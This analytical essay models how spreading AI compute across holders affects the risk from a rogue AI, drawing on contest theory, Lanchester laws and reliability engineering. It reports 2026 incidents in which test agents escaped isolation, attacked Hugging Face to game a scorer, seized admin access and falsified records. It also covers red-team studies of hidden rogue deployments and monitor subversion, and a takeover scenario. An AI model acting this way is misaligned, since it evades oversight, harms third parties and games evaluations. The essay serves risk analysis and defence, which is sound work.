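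An owner that has lost control of its entire fleet can move from the top row to the bottom one by switching everything off. The shutdown is ruinous for the owner while it lasts, but it greatly helps the defenders as a group, because they give up nothing they still controlled and the ratio goes from 3 back to 749.

### How long the rogue AI keeps it

The compute a rogue AI gets from captured chips depends on how many it captures and how long it runs them. One H100-equivalent running for a day provides one H100-day. A rogue AI with 20,000 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the world's stock, gets 600,000 H100-days in a 30-day month. Google's fleet of about 5 million H100-equivalents would provide about 5 million H100-days in one day, more than the rogue AI's own chips provide in eight months.

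The next table adds up both sides' compute over a 30-day fight that begins when the rogue AI captures the 25% holder's whole fleet. It assumes that the fleet stays off for the rest of the month once the owner cuts the power.

| Time until the owner cuts the power | Ratio of compute over the month |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 560 to 1 |
| 1 day | 80 to 1 |
| 1 week | 13 to 1 |
| Not within the month | 3 to 1 |

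Adding up the hours treats them all as equally valuable, and they may not be. Training a better model takes weeks, so a rogue AI that lost power on the second day would gain little from the attempt. But if it used its first hours to break into other systems and leave copies of itself there, those copies would keep running after the owner shut down the original machines. The 80 to 1 ratio in the table could then be too optimistic.

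A rogue AI is also unlikely to keep control of a large number of chips for long, unless it has some way to keep the owner from acting. If it took over all of a cloud company's chips, it would have to stop the customers' jobs, and the customers would complain within minutes, whereas its use of a few hundred chips could pass for one more research project.

### What an owner needs to switch off a data centre

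Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider how governments could stop dangerous AI systems, including in an emergency. They think that if the AI runs only in data centres, shutting it down is "relatively technically straightforward". The harder step is first finding out which machines it is running on. In the optimistic case, it has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. If it has spread across personal computers, they think finding every copy could be effectively impossible, and it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible at all. Their research ideas include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

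The same paper gives each measure a preliminary grade for how ready the technology is. The highest grade, which means there is no technological hurdle, goes to data-centre controls such as switches that disable the chips, to physical inspections, and to the tracking of chip shipments. The lowest grade goes to controls inside the chips and to software that monitors or restricts what the chips do. The paper adds that software may be easier to subvert.

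A compromised holder can cancel the rogue AI's credentials, disconnect the captured machines from the network, or cut their power. Cancelling credentials is easiest, but the AI keeps any access the holder hasn't found. Disconnected machines can keep computing but can't affect anything outside the building. Cutting the power is the only option that doesn't require trusting the software on the captured machines, and people on site can do it by hand.

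When an AI developer runs its models in another company's data centre, either company can stop the work, and a rogue AI that has deceived the developer may not have deceived the data centre's owner. Google owns its chips and develops its own models, so it doesn't have this separation between companies, though it does have different teams.

### How much an AI could take from inside a company

The most careful evidence on this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they use and monitor AI agents. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

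METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. In its later progress report, METR specified that the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

*Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how the researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. He found that an AI assistant might be able to start an unmonitored set of cloud machines with only enough capacity for about one copy of an existing frontier model. More generally, an agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee it was working for could use. To run copies of itself on that compute, it would also need its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people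 have to approve access to those.

Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring might well miss any particular bad action. But an agent would need many actions to achieve anything important, and he expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most, and undo most of the damage. The agents were also poor strategists. He collected 16 good and 16 bad plans for subverting the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the good plans from the bad.

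These findings warrant caution because any of the four companies could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and all of them could make redactions. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. No other developer took part, so the findings don't cover SpaceXAI or any Chinese company.

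The findings are also ageing. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a repeat by late November, though it has published narrower work:

- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.
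- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This was about AI systems speeding up AI research and not about rogue deployments.
- Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

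Better access may help. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic says six people from METR are getting much the same access to its offices and researchers as its employees. Until METR repeats the exercise, its spring conclusion is best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises while isolated from the internet and from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises.

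Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, whose main purpose seems to have been to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked. The investigators found agents cooperating on projects that none could have managed alone, but these projects were aimed at cheating on a test, not acquiring compute.

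The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, programs that process datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines under common control. They went from running code in one worker to this kind of access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also took over one customer's application on Modal, a company that rents out cloud computers, but Modal confirmed that its platform and the barriers between its customers held.

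None of this gave the agents much compute. Ordinary servers handle dataset processing, so the 41 workers probably had no AI chips. Even if each had been a server with eight H100s, they would have had 328 chips in total, or 0.0016% of the world's stock.

The agents' more important resource was the compute they ran on. OpenAI had assigned it to them for the exercises, but they used it for something else. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that one H100-equivalent produces about 40 million tokens a day. If each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, they would have needed about 130 H100-equivalents. Allowing ten times as much for a larger model and the long inputs agents read gives about 1,300.

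The table compares these amounts with a fleet. The first three rows are rough guesses that lean high.

| Case | H100-equivalents | Time | H100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small rogue deployment inside a company | 200 | 3 weeks | 4,200 |
| The 1,200 OpenAI agents | 1,300 | 5 days | 6,500 |
| The 41 Hugging Face workers | 328 | 3 days | about 1,000 |
| A rogue AI with 0.1% of the world's compute | 20,000 | 30 days | 600,000 |
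| Google's whole fleet | 5 million | 1 day | 5 million |

The first three rows total less than 12,000 H100-days. A rogue AI with a thousandth of the world's compute would get that much from its own chips in about 14 hours.

On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different internal model gained full administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research cloud. This was the closest that agents came to controlling a fleet. An administrator can start and stop programs on every machine in a cluster, so the early stage of a real capture might look like this. OpenAI hasn't given the cluster's size. Its research cloud provided the isolated test computers that agents work in, and nothing in the company's account of that day suggests that the agents could command the chips that run its models. An alert went off the same day, and staff began shutting the agents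 out within hours.

The evidence for 19 July is weaker than the evidence for the attack, because the independent investigators were not asked to look at it. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. The investigators' own work was also limited. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale.

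Agents gained even less in other 2026 incidents. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major cases of agents leaving their test environments and taking unauthorised actions. One is the Hugging Face attack. In another, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. The third took place during a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Moody objects that the word "rogue" misleadingly compares agents with humans. The July agents only partly meet the definition used here, since they broke their operators' rules but their operators could still turn them off.

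### What it took to stop the agents

OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face, which faded as many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack was over and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents in a related test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal software store, and they took the store offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

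Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it acted much faster. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked the test and temporarily cut all outgoing network traffic from the research environment. By 23 July, it had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On 29 July, it found and stopped one more version that had been running with little traffic.

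Noticing the problem took most of the time, with twelve days passing between 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet, and the first containment measures. If a rogue AI held a 25% holder's whole fleet for twelve days, the ratio over a month would be about 7 to 1. A capture of that size would presumably attract attention much sooner, but the straggler of 29 July shows that even a company in full control of its machines can take more than a week to find everything.

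On 25 July OpenAI also deliberately halted all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. In September another research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months.

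The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported OpenAI's statement that it had resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and it fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation. The company said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

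These pauses are good evidence that an owner can stop its most valuable work and is sometimes willing to, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a rogue AI that had captured the fleet. OpenAI still had its credentials, network and power, and its models did nothing to prevent the order from taking effect. The pauses also covered particular models and uses, so OpenAI didn't have to turn off its data centres or stop serving customers. An owner that had to do both would have a much stronger reason to hesitate, and each hour of delay would give the rogue AI more compute.

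Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the danger is a capture that the owner never notices. Her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes the incident as "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Writing in late August 2026, she expected frontier agents to be able to maintain a hidden, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months. In her scenario, the deployment weakens the systems meant to detect it and recruits newer models as the company builds them. The agents come to control the company as it hands over more of its work.

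The best argument against her timing is METR's finding that agents were bad at stealth and strategy in the spring. But she points out that the July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and could easily have tried to fool people. There is also evidence of gaps in monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

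The kind of capture Cotra describes would avoid the trade-off between size and duration. The company would keep paying for electricity and buying new chips, and a tally of legitimate compute would still include all of its chips.

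## How a compute ratio turns into winning or losing

The defenders' chance of winning depends on the curve that converts shares of compute into outcomes, so a compute ratio such as 3 to 1 or 999 to 1 is not enough to determine it. The shape of the curve also determines whether concentration is dangerous. If the curve is a straight line, concentration makes no difference.

### The strategy-stealing argument

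The best-known case for the straight line is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines humans, helped by AI systems that do what they want, competing for influence over the long-run future with unaligned AI, whose goals differ from theirs. He assumes that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use, humans with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence useful for many goals. If humans control 99% of the resources, they can split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group can use its own version of the unaligned AI's strategy. All hundred parties should then do equally well on average, so the humans should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano thought they could do better in practice, for example by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down.

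The mathematics behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares always add up to 1, and the rules treat all players alike. She proved that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, and knows how the other side will choose its actions, it can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average. With k = 100, such a coalition with 99% of the players can get at least 99% of the prize on average.

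In the proof, the majority divides itself into k − 1 teams, each as big as the minority, and any players left over do as they like. Each team picks its actions at random with the same probabilities as the minority. Because the rules treat everyone alike, each team expects the same share as the minority, so the minority can expect at most 1/k. The teams don't have to coordinate with one another, which Taylor thought was important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

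The straight line is a slight idealisation, because the guarantee rises in steps, at a half, two thirds, three quarters and so on. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. If a rogue AI with 0.1% of the world's compute captured a holder with 25%, the defenders would have 74.9%, just short of three quarters, and the theorem would guarantee them only two thirds of the prize.

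If outcomes follow the line, the expected outcome equals the expected legitimate share of compute. As the mean and variance model showed, that share doesn't depend on the number of holders, so the objection about concentration fails. But an expected outcome of 99% can mean either keeping 99% of the future for certain or having a 99% chance of keeping all of it. In a fight that one side wins outright, it means the second, which leaves a 1% chance of losing everything.

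### Where copying fails

Christiano told a critic that he wrote the essay to pin down an assumption for use in other arguments. The essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. If humans can't align their own AI systems, the unaligned AI has a cognitive advantage that they can't copy. An unaligned AI could also start a war, a pandemic or a food shortage, which would hurt humans far more than the AI. Laws, customs and disagreements slow humans down, and keeping their own AI safe may make it less capable. Christiano added in the comments that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

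Readers disagreed about how far the assumption holds given such a list of exceptions. Christiano suggested looking for ways to make it approximately true, while one critic, citing many of the same exceptions, called it more or less totally false.

Two of the problems matter most in a fight with a rogue AI. Taylor's model has a prize of fixed size, but a rogue AI might destroy things, and the defenders would gain nothing by copying that. The defenders also have to know what the AI is doing, which is hard if it is hiding. Even a strategy they can see may be useless to them because, as Taylor acknowledged, the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as where one is. For example, a plan to hide in machines that nobody checks is of little use to the companies that own them.

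Wei Dai argued in the comments that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, such as failing to copy a subtle strategy because the user doesn't understand it. Christiano replied that the user's wish would be something broad, such as gaining influence and staying in control of it. The AI carrying it out would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of what resources are worth would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know. They didn't resolve the disagreement. Dai thought Christiano was using a narrow sense of "short-term preferences" to argue that the AI was safe and a broad one to argue that it was competitive, and another commenter listed six things the phrase could mean. Christiano's reply also relies on a training method that was still a proposal.

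If these objections are right, a rogue AI with 0.1% of the compute has more than a 0.1% chance of winning. The linear model would then understate the risk at small compute shares, the range that matters most to the optimistic argument.

### A formula for contests

Economists have a formula for contests in which resources help but don't settle the outcome. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits it to Gordon Tullock, who studied rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a prize such as a government favour. Hirshleifer points out that battles, elections, lawsuits and even sibling rivalries have the same structure. If the compute ratio is R, the defenders' chance of winning is

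Rᵐ / (Rᵐ + 1).

The exponent m measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. If m is 0, the contest is a coin toss. As m increases, the side with more resources wins more reliably, and in the limit it always wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, explain m in terms of noise. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. A low m means more noise, so luck often outweighs effort.

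The table shows the defenders' chance of losing.

| Compute ratio | m = 1/2 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 to 1 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 100 to 1 | 9.1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 to 1 | 26% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 37% | 25% | 10% |

With m = 1, the defenders' chance of winning equals their share of the compute, which is the strategy-stealing assumption. With m = 1/2, even a 999 to 1 advantage leaves the defenders with a 3.1% chance of losing, so the optimistic argument needs m to be about 1 or higher.

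Averaging the compute before calculating the risk understates the danger. In the earlier example of the 25% holder, the expected legitimate share converted to a ratio of about 285 to 1. With m = 2, the formula gives the defenders a 1 in 81,000 chance of losing at that ratio. Their actual chance is about 1 in 1,000, roughly 80 times higher, because in one year out of a hundred their compute advantage is only 3 to 1, and at that ratio they lose a tenth of the time.

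### One holder against four

In the earlier model, each holder has an independent 2% chance of being compromised each year. Suppose the rogue AI captures all of a compromised holder's compute and has no other compute. If one holder has all the world's compute, the defenders have a 2% chance of losing each year, whatever m is, because the rogue AI gets either all of the compute or none of it.

With four equal holders there are intermediate cases.

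| Holders that fall | Chance in a year | Compute ratio | Chance of losing, m = 1/2 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | no rogue compute | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 7.5% | 3 to 1 | 37% | 25% | 10% |
| Two | 0.23% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three | 0.003% | 1 to 3 | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| Four | 1 in 6.25 million | no defenders' compute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Overall** | | | **2.9%** | **2%** | **0.87%** |

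Dividing the compute among four holders leaves the risk unchanged if m is 1, cuts it by more than half if m is 2, and raises it by nearly half if m is 1/2.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. The average height of two points on a curve is greater than the curve's height midway between them if the curve bends upwards, lower if it bends downwards, and equal if it is straight. With one holder, the rogue AI gets either none of the compute or all of it. With four holders, some of the probability moves to the outcomes in between, mostly to the one where the rogue AI has a quarter of the compute. On a straight line, a quarter of the compute gives the rogue AI a 25% chance of winning. The curve for m = 2 is below the line there, at 10%, so losing one of four holders does less than a quarter of the harm of losing everything. The curve for m = 1/2 is above the line, at 37%, so the frequent small losses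 do more harm in total than the rare large ones they replace.

The curve for m = 2 is S-shaped, bending upwards until the rogue AI has half the compute and downwards after that. Dispersal helps here because the rogue AI is very unlikely to capture more than half the compute. If each holder had more than a 50% chance of being compromised, dispersal would make the rogue AI more likely to win.

Under this formula, dispersing compute can cut the risk by a much larger factor than it can raise it. As m grows without limit, the risk with four holders falls to 0.12%, about a seventeenth of the risk with one holder. As m approaches 0, each side's chance of winning approaches 50% in any fight that leaves both with some compute, and the risk with four holders rises to 3.9%, about twice the risk with one holder.

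The case against dispersal also fits badly with the optimistic argument. If m is 1/2, a rogue AI with only 0.1% of the compute has a 3.1% chance of winning any fight it starts, which is more than the total risk from compromises in the table. Someone who opposes dispersal on these grounds should doubt that a 999-to-1 compute advantage is safe.

### Lanchester's law

Military theorists have studied the value of numbers for over a century. In 1914 the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a model in which each side destroys the other at a rate proportional to its own size. Let A and B be the sizes of the two forces, and a and b the effectiveness of each of their units. Then

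dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant. Fighting strength therefore increases with the square of numbers, which gives the square law its name. If three units fight one equally effective unit, the constant is 9 − 1 = 8, and the larger side has √8, or about 2.8, units left when the smaller side is gone. The smaller side would need to be nine times as effective per unit to fight to a draw. At 999 to 1, it would need to be about a million times as effective.

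Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's model does not include luck. The stronger force always wins, so the model corresponds to Tullock's formula as m goes to infinity, not to m = 2. The square in Lanchester's law only determines how much better a small force's units must be to make up for its size. To get m = 2, one must also assume that the odds of winning are proportional to fighting strength.

The square law may not describe a fight with a rogue AI, because it assumes that every unit can find and attack the enemy. If the rogue AI is hiding, most of the defenders' compute has no target, while the defenders' data centres are easy to find. Lanchester also proposed a linear law for ancient combat, in which soldiers fought one to one and strength was proportional to numbers.

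Neither Lanchester law fits real battles well. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) found that in most cases the square law had not held up against historical data. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reports that neither law fits the data from that Second World War campaign. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* adds daily data from the tank battle at Kursk, and again finds that none of the basic laws fits particularly well or consistently does better than the others. Since historians haven't settled on an exponent even for tanks, which can be counted, there is little reason to trust one borrowed from these battles for AI.

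Hirshleifer also proposes a different kind of formula for conflicts in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Those conditions sound more like a hunt for a rogue AI. In this version, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' resources, not on their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(−kD)).

Here D is the defenders' share of the compute minus the rogue AI's, and k measures how much that difference matters. Even a side with no resources keeps some chance of winning. Suppose k is about 6.9, so that a rogue AI with no compute still wins once in a thousand. In the example above, the defenders' risk of losing would then be 2.1% with one holder and 0.44% with four. Because a rogue AI with no compute can still win, no arrangement of compute removes all the risk, but this doesn't in itself make dispersal a bad idea.

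### One break-in or a long plan

The fight would probably take place largely on computer networks, where many people think attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw while defenders have to close them all. Suppose there are ten flaws, any one of which would let the rogue AI win, and the two sides race to find each one first, with chances proportional to their compute. A rogue AI with a quarter of the compute would lose all ten races 5.6% of the time, so it would win 94% of the time. With four holders, the overall risk would be 7.3% a year, compared with 2% for one holder. That is almost as high as the 7.8% chance that at least one of the four falls, because losing any of them is nearly as bad as losing them all. Even if the defenders had 999 times as much compute, the rogue AI would have a 1% chance of finding at least one of the ten flaws first, and with a thousand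 flaws it would have a 63% chance.

But a break-in is rarely enough to win. If the rogue AI has to complete several steps and the defenders can stop it at any of them, each additional step lowers its chance of winning. If it had a quarter of the compute and had to win two races on the same terms, it would succeed one time in sixteen. The overall risk with four holders would then be 0.53%, about a quarter of the risk with one.

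The incidents of 2026 fit the idea that breaking in is easier than turning a break-in into lasting control. The July attack on Hugging Face spread within hours but yielded very little compute. Rein's exercise at Anthropic also supports this, since he expected the company to catch an agent that needed many bad actions, even if it might miss any single one. This suggests that m is low for getting in and higher for winning overall. But these agents were bad at strategy, and better strategists might need fewer steps or hide them more successfully.

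### What games reveal about m

The closest thing to a measurement of m for AI comes from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He had each pair of saved model versions play 1,024 games and rated them with the Elo system used in chess. In the range where more compute helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points.

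In the standard Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so 500 points means odds of about 18 to 1, or 10 to the power of 1.25, which makes m about 1.25. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time, which corresponds to m = 1. He points out that a much simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of winning is exactly proportional to compute. Jones credits Christiano with making him aware of this model.

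If m is 1.25, the risk in the four-holder example is 1.6%, only slightly below the 2% for one holder. But a rogue AI that had just captured a fleet would mostly use it to run existing models, so compute used during play may be a better guide than training compute. Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play. If that trade-off holds along the whole slope, the exponent for compute used during play is about 1.06, and dividing compute among several holders would barely change the risk.

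*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength is a power law in compute with similar exponents for both games. The paper measured strength with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength grows as compute to the power m, this model gives Tullock's formula exactly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that the power law is equivalent to Elo ratings that rise with the logarithm of compute, as in Hex.

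These games are fairer than a fight with a rogue AI would be, because both players can see the whole board and neither can destroy it. The power law also holds only within a range of compute. In Hex, a model with too little compute plays no better than random, and one that already plays perfectly gains nothing from more. On a 9×9 board, Jones could train a model to almost perfect play in under three hours on one ordinary graphics card, so even an opponent with a thousand times as much compute would have little advantage.

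Some real tasks may have a similar ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on training grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget who benefit only from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap between the two eventually disappears on any measure with an upper bound, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The gap persists on some unbounded measures, including strength at games and the length of tasks a model can complete. Whether the relevant measure is bounded can depend on how the model is used. A programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours cares about its success rate, which can't exceed 100%, while one who wants to give it ever longer jobs will always benefit from a stronger model.

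The paper is about long-run training, but the distinction also matters in a fight. If a rogue AI needs only enough skill to design one dangerous pathogen, the defenders' extra compute does little to make that design fail, so m is close to 0 for that part of the contest. Finding and stopping the plan is a separate task, and more compute may keep helping there.

Direct estimates of m for a real fight are unlikely to arrive in time to be useful. Jia and colleagues found few empirical studies of contest functions even in fields with plenty of data, partly because researchers usually can't observe effort and have to use a proxy such as troop numbers. Competing formulas also fit the same results about equally well. Jia and colleagues add that an estimate requires each side to have beaten the other at least once, because if one side wins every contest, the estimate of its advantage grows without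 limit. Defenders have not yet lost a fight for control of the world's compute, so that requirement isn't met. Losses would also be rare if defenders had 999 times as much compute as the rogue AI. They would almost always win if m were 1 or 2, and would lose only about one fight in 33 if m were 1/2.

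## Failures that strike several holders at once

In the four-holder examples, each holder falls independently of the others. If one flaw can bring down all four, dividing the compute among them gives much less protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) mention an aircraft that crashed even though its designers had tripled a system for safety, because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts.

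The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components, for one shared reason, during the period a risk assessment covers. For compute, a common cause is a single fault or event that compromises several holders during the same fight, though not necessarily at the same moment. A second holder that falls to the same flaw a week later still counts if the defenders haven't recovered the first.

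When several components fail together, the shared cause is often a bad procedure or poor training. After one component fails, nuclear plant operators have often tried to show that its backups were sound by testing them or comparing individual parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't accept a successful test as evidence that a shared failure was impossible, because the faulty procedure that caused the first failure may also apply to the backups. Similarly, if an intruder breaches one cloud company but not its rivals, the rivals may still have the same weakness.

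### The common-cause fraction

In 1974 the nuclear industry introduced a simple measure of this exposure, the beta factor. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023) found 20 versions of the method. The original version splits a component's failure rate into a fraction β, which comes from events that strike every copy together, and the remaining 1 − β, which comes from events that strike one copy alone. For compute, β is the fraction of each holder's probability of compromise that comes from common causes.

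Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of compromise each year and the common-cause fraction is 10% (both invented figures). Each holder then has a 0.2% chance of falling to a common cause and a 1.8% chance of falling alone. With N holders, the chance that they all fall in the same year is very nearly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ᴺ.

The annual chance of losing every holder is 2% with one holder, 0.23% with two and 0.2% with four. The second term, for independent failures, shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first doesn't depend on N, so even a thousand holders would all fall together about once in 500 years. If four holders failed independently, the chance would be 1 in 6.25 million, so a common-cause fraction of 10% makes a total loss 12,500 times as likely. Halving the common-cause fraction would halve the remaining risk, while adding more holders would barely reduce it.

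The average legitimate share is still 98%. The chance that at least one of four holders fails in a year drops slightly, from 7.8% to 7.2%, because some of the failures now happen together. A world with a dangerous shared weakness could therefore have slightly fewer years with an incident than one without it.

In the contest formula, common causes matter most when compute reliably decides who wins. With four holders and m = 2, adding a common cause raises the defenders' yearly risk of losing from 0.87% to 0.98%. If the side with more compute always wins, the risk rises from 0.12% to 0.30%, and two thirds of that 0.30% comes from the common cause.

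These figures assume that the rogue AI captures all the compute that the common cause exposes. An event that only shut machines down would have to shut down 99% of the legitimate compute to lower the ratio from 999 to 10.

Nobody yet knows the real fraction. Govardhan Rao and colleagues explain that engineers estimate β from records of past failures or ask experts to score a system's defences, such as the separation between its components and the training of its staff. Even the methods that use records need expert judgement, and AI companies have no long record of compromises. The original method works well for two copies but predicts lower reliability than engineers observe in systems with many copies, presumably because some common causes affect only a few of them. The 0.2% floor is therefore probably too high for a large number of holders. But an event doesn't have to affect every holder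 to be disastrous, since capturing those with three quarters of the compute would leave the defenders outnumbered 3 to 1.

### What correlated holders are worth

The correlation r from the mean and variance model is closely related to the common-cause fraction. In the example above it works out at 0.098, and the two are nearly equal whenever compromises are rare. The variance of the legitimate share was p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)], where H is the concentration index. For N equal holders H is 1/N, and the bracket becomes

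(1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

For independent holders the bracket would be 1 divided by their number. So N correlated holders keep the variance as low as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If r is 0.1, four holders are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, ten to 5.3 and a hundred to 9.2. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

For unequal holders, the same adjustment gives 1 / (H + r(1 − H)) independent holders. At the end of 2025, ownership of the world's AI chips was as concentrated as if about 7.9 companies held equal shares. That is equivalent to 4.7 independent holders if r = 0.1 and 3.3 if r = 0.2.

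Even these reduced numbers can be too reassuring. With a common-cause fraction of 10%, a vast number of small holders has the same standard deviation as ten independent ones, about 4.4 percentage points. But the small holders have a 1 in 500 chance of losing all the compute in a year, while the ten independent holders have less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing at least half of it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

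Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program. They run all the versions together and take the majority's answer, so that a mistake in one version does no harm. This method, N-version programming, dates from 1978. Its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems, but people are experimenting with the method again now that language models have made code cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

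Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already passed several million tests.

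Six of the programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would imply about 127 if failures were independent. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together.

The gap is even larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one such case would be expected if failures were independent. Yet the average correlation implied by the published counts is under 2%. By the formula above, the 27 programs were worth about 18 independent ones, which makes the problem look mild.

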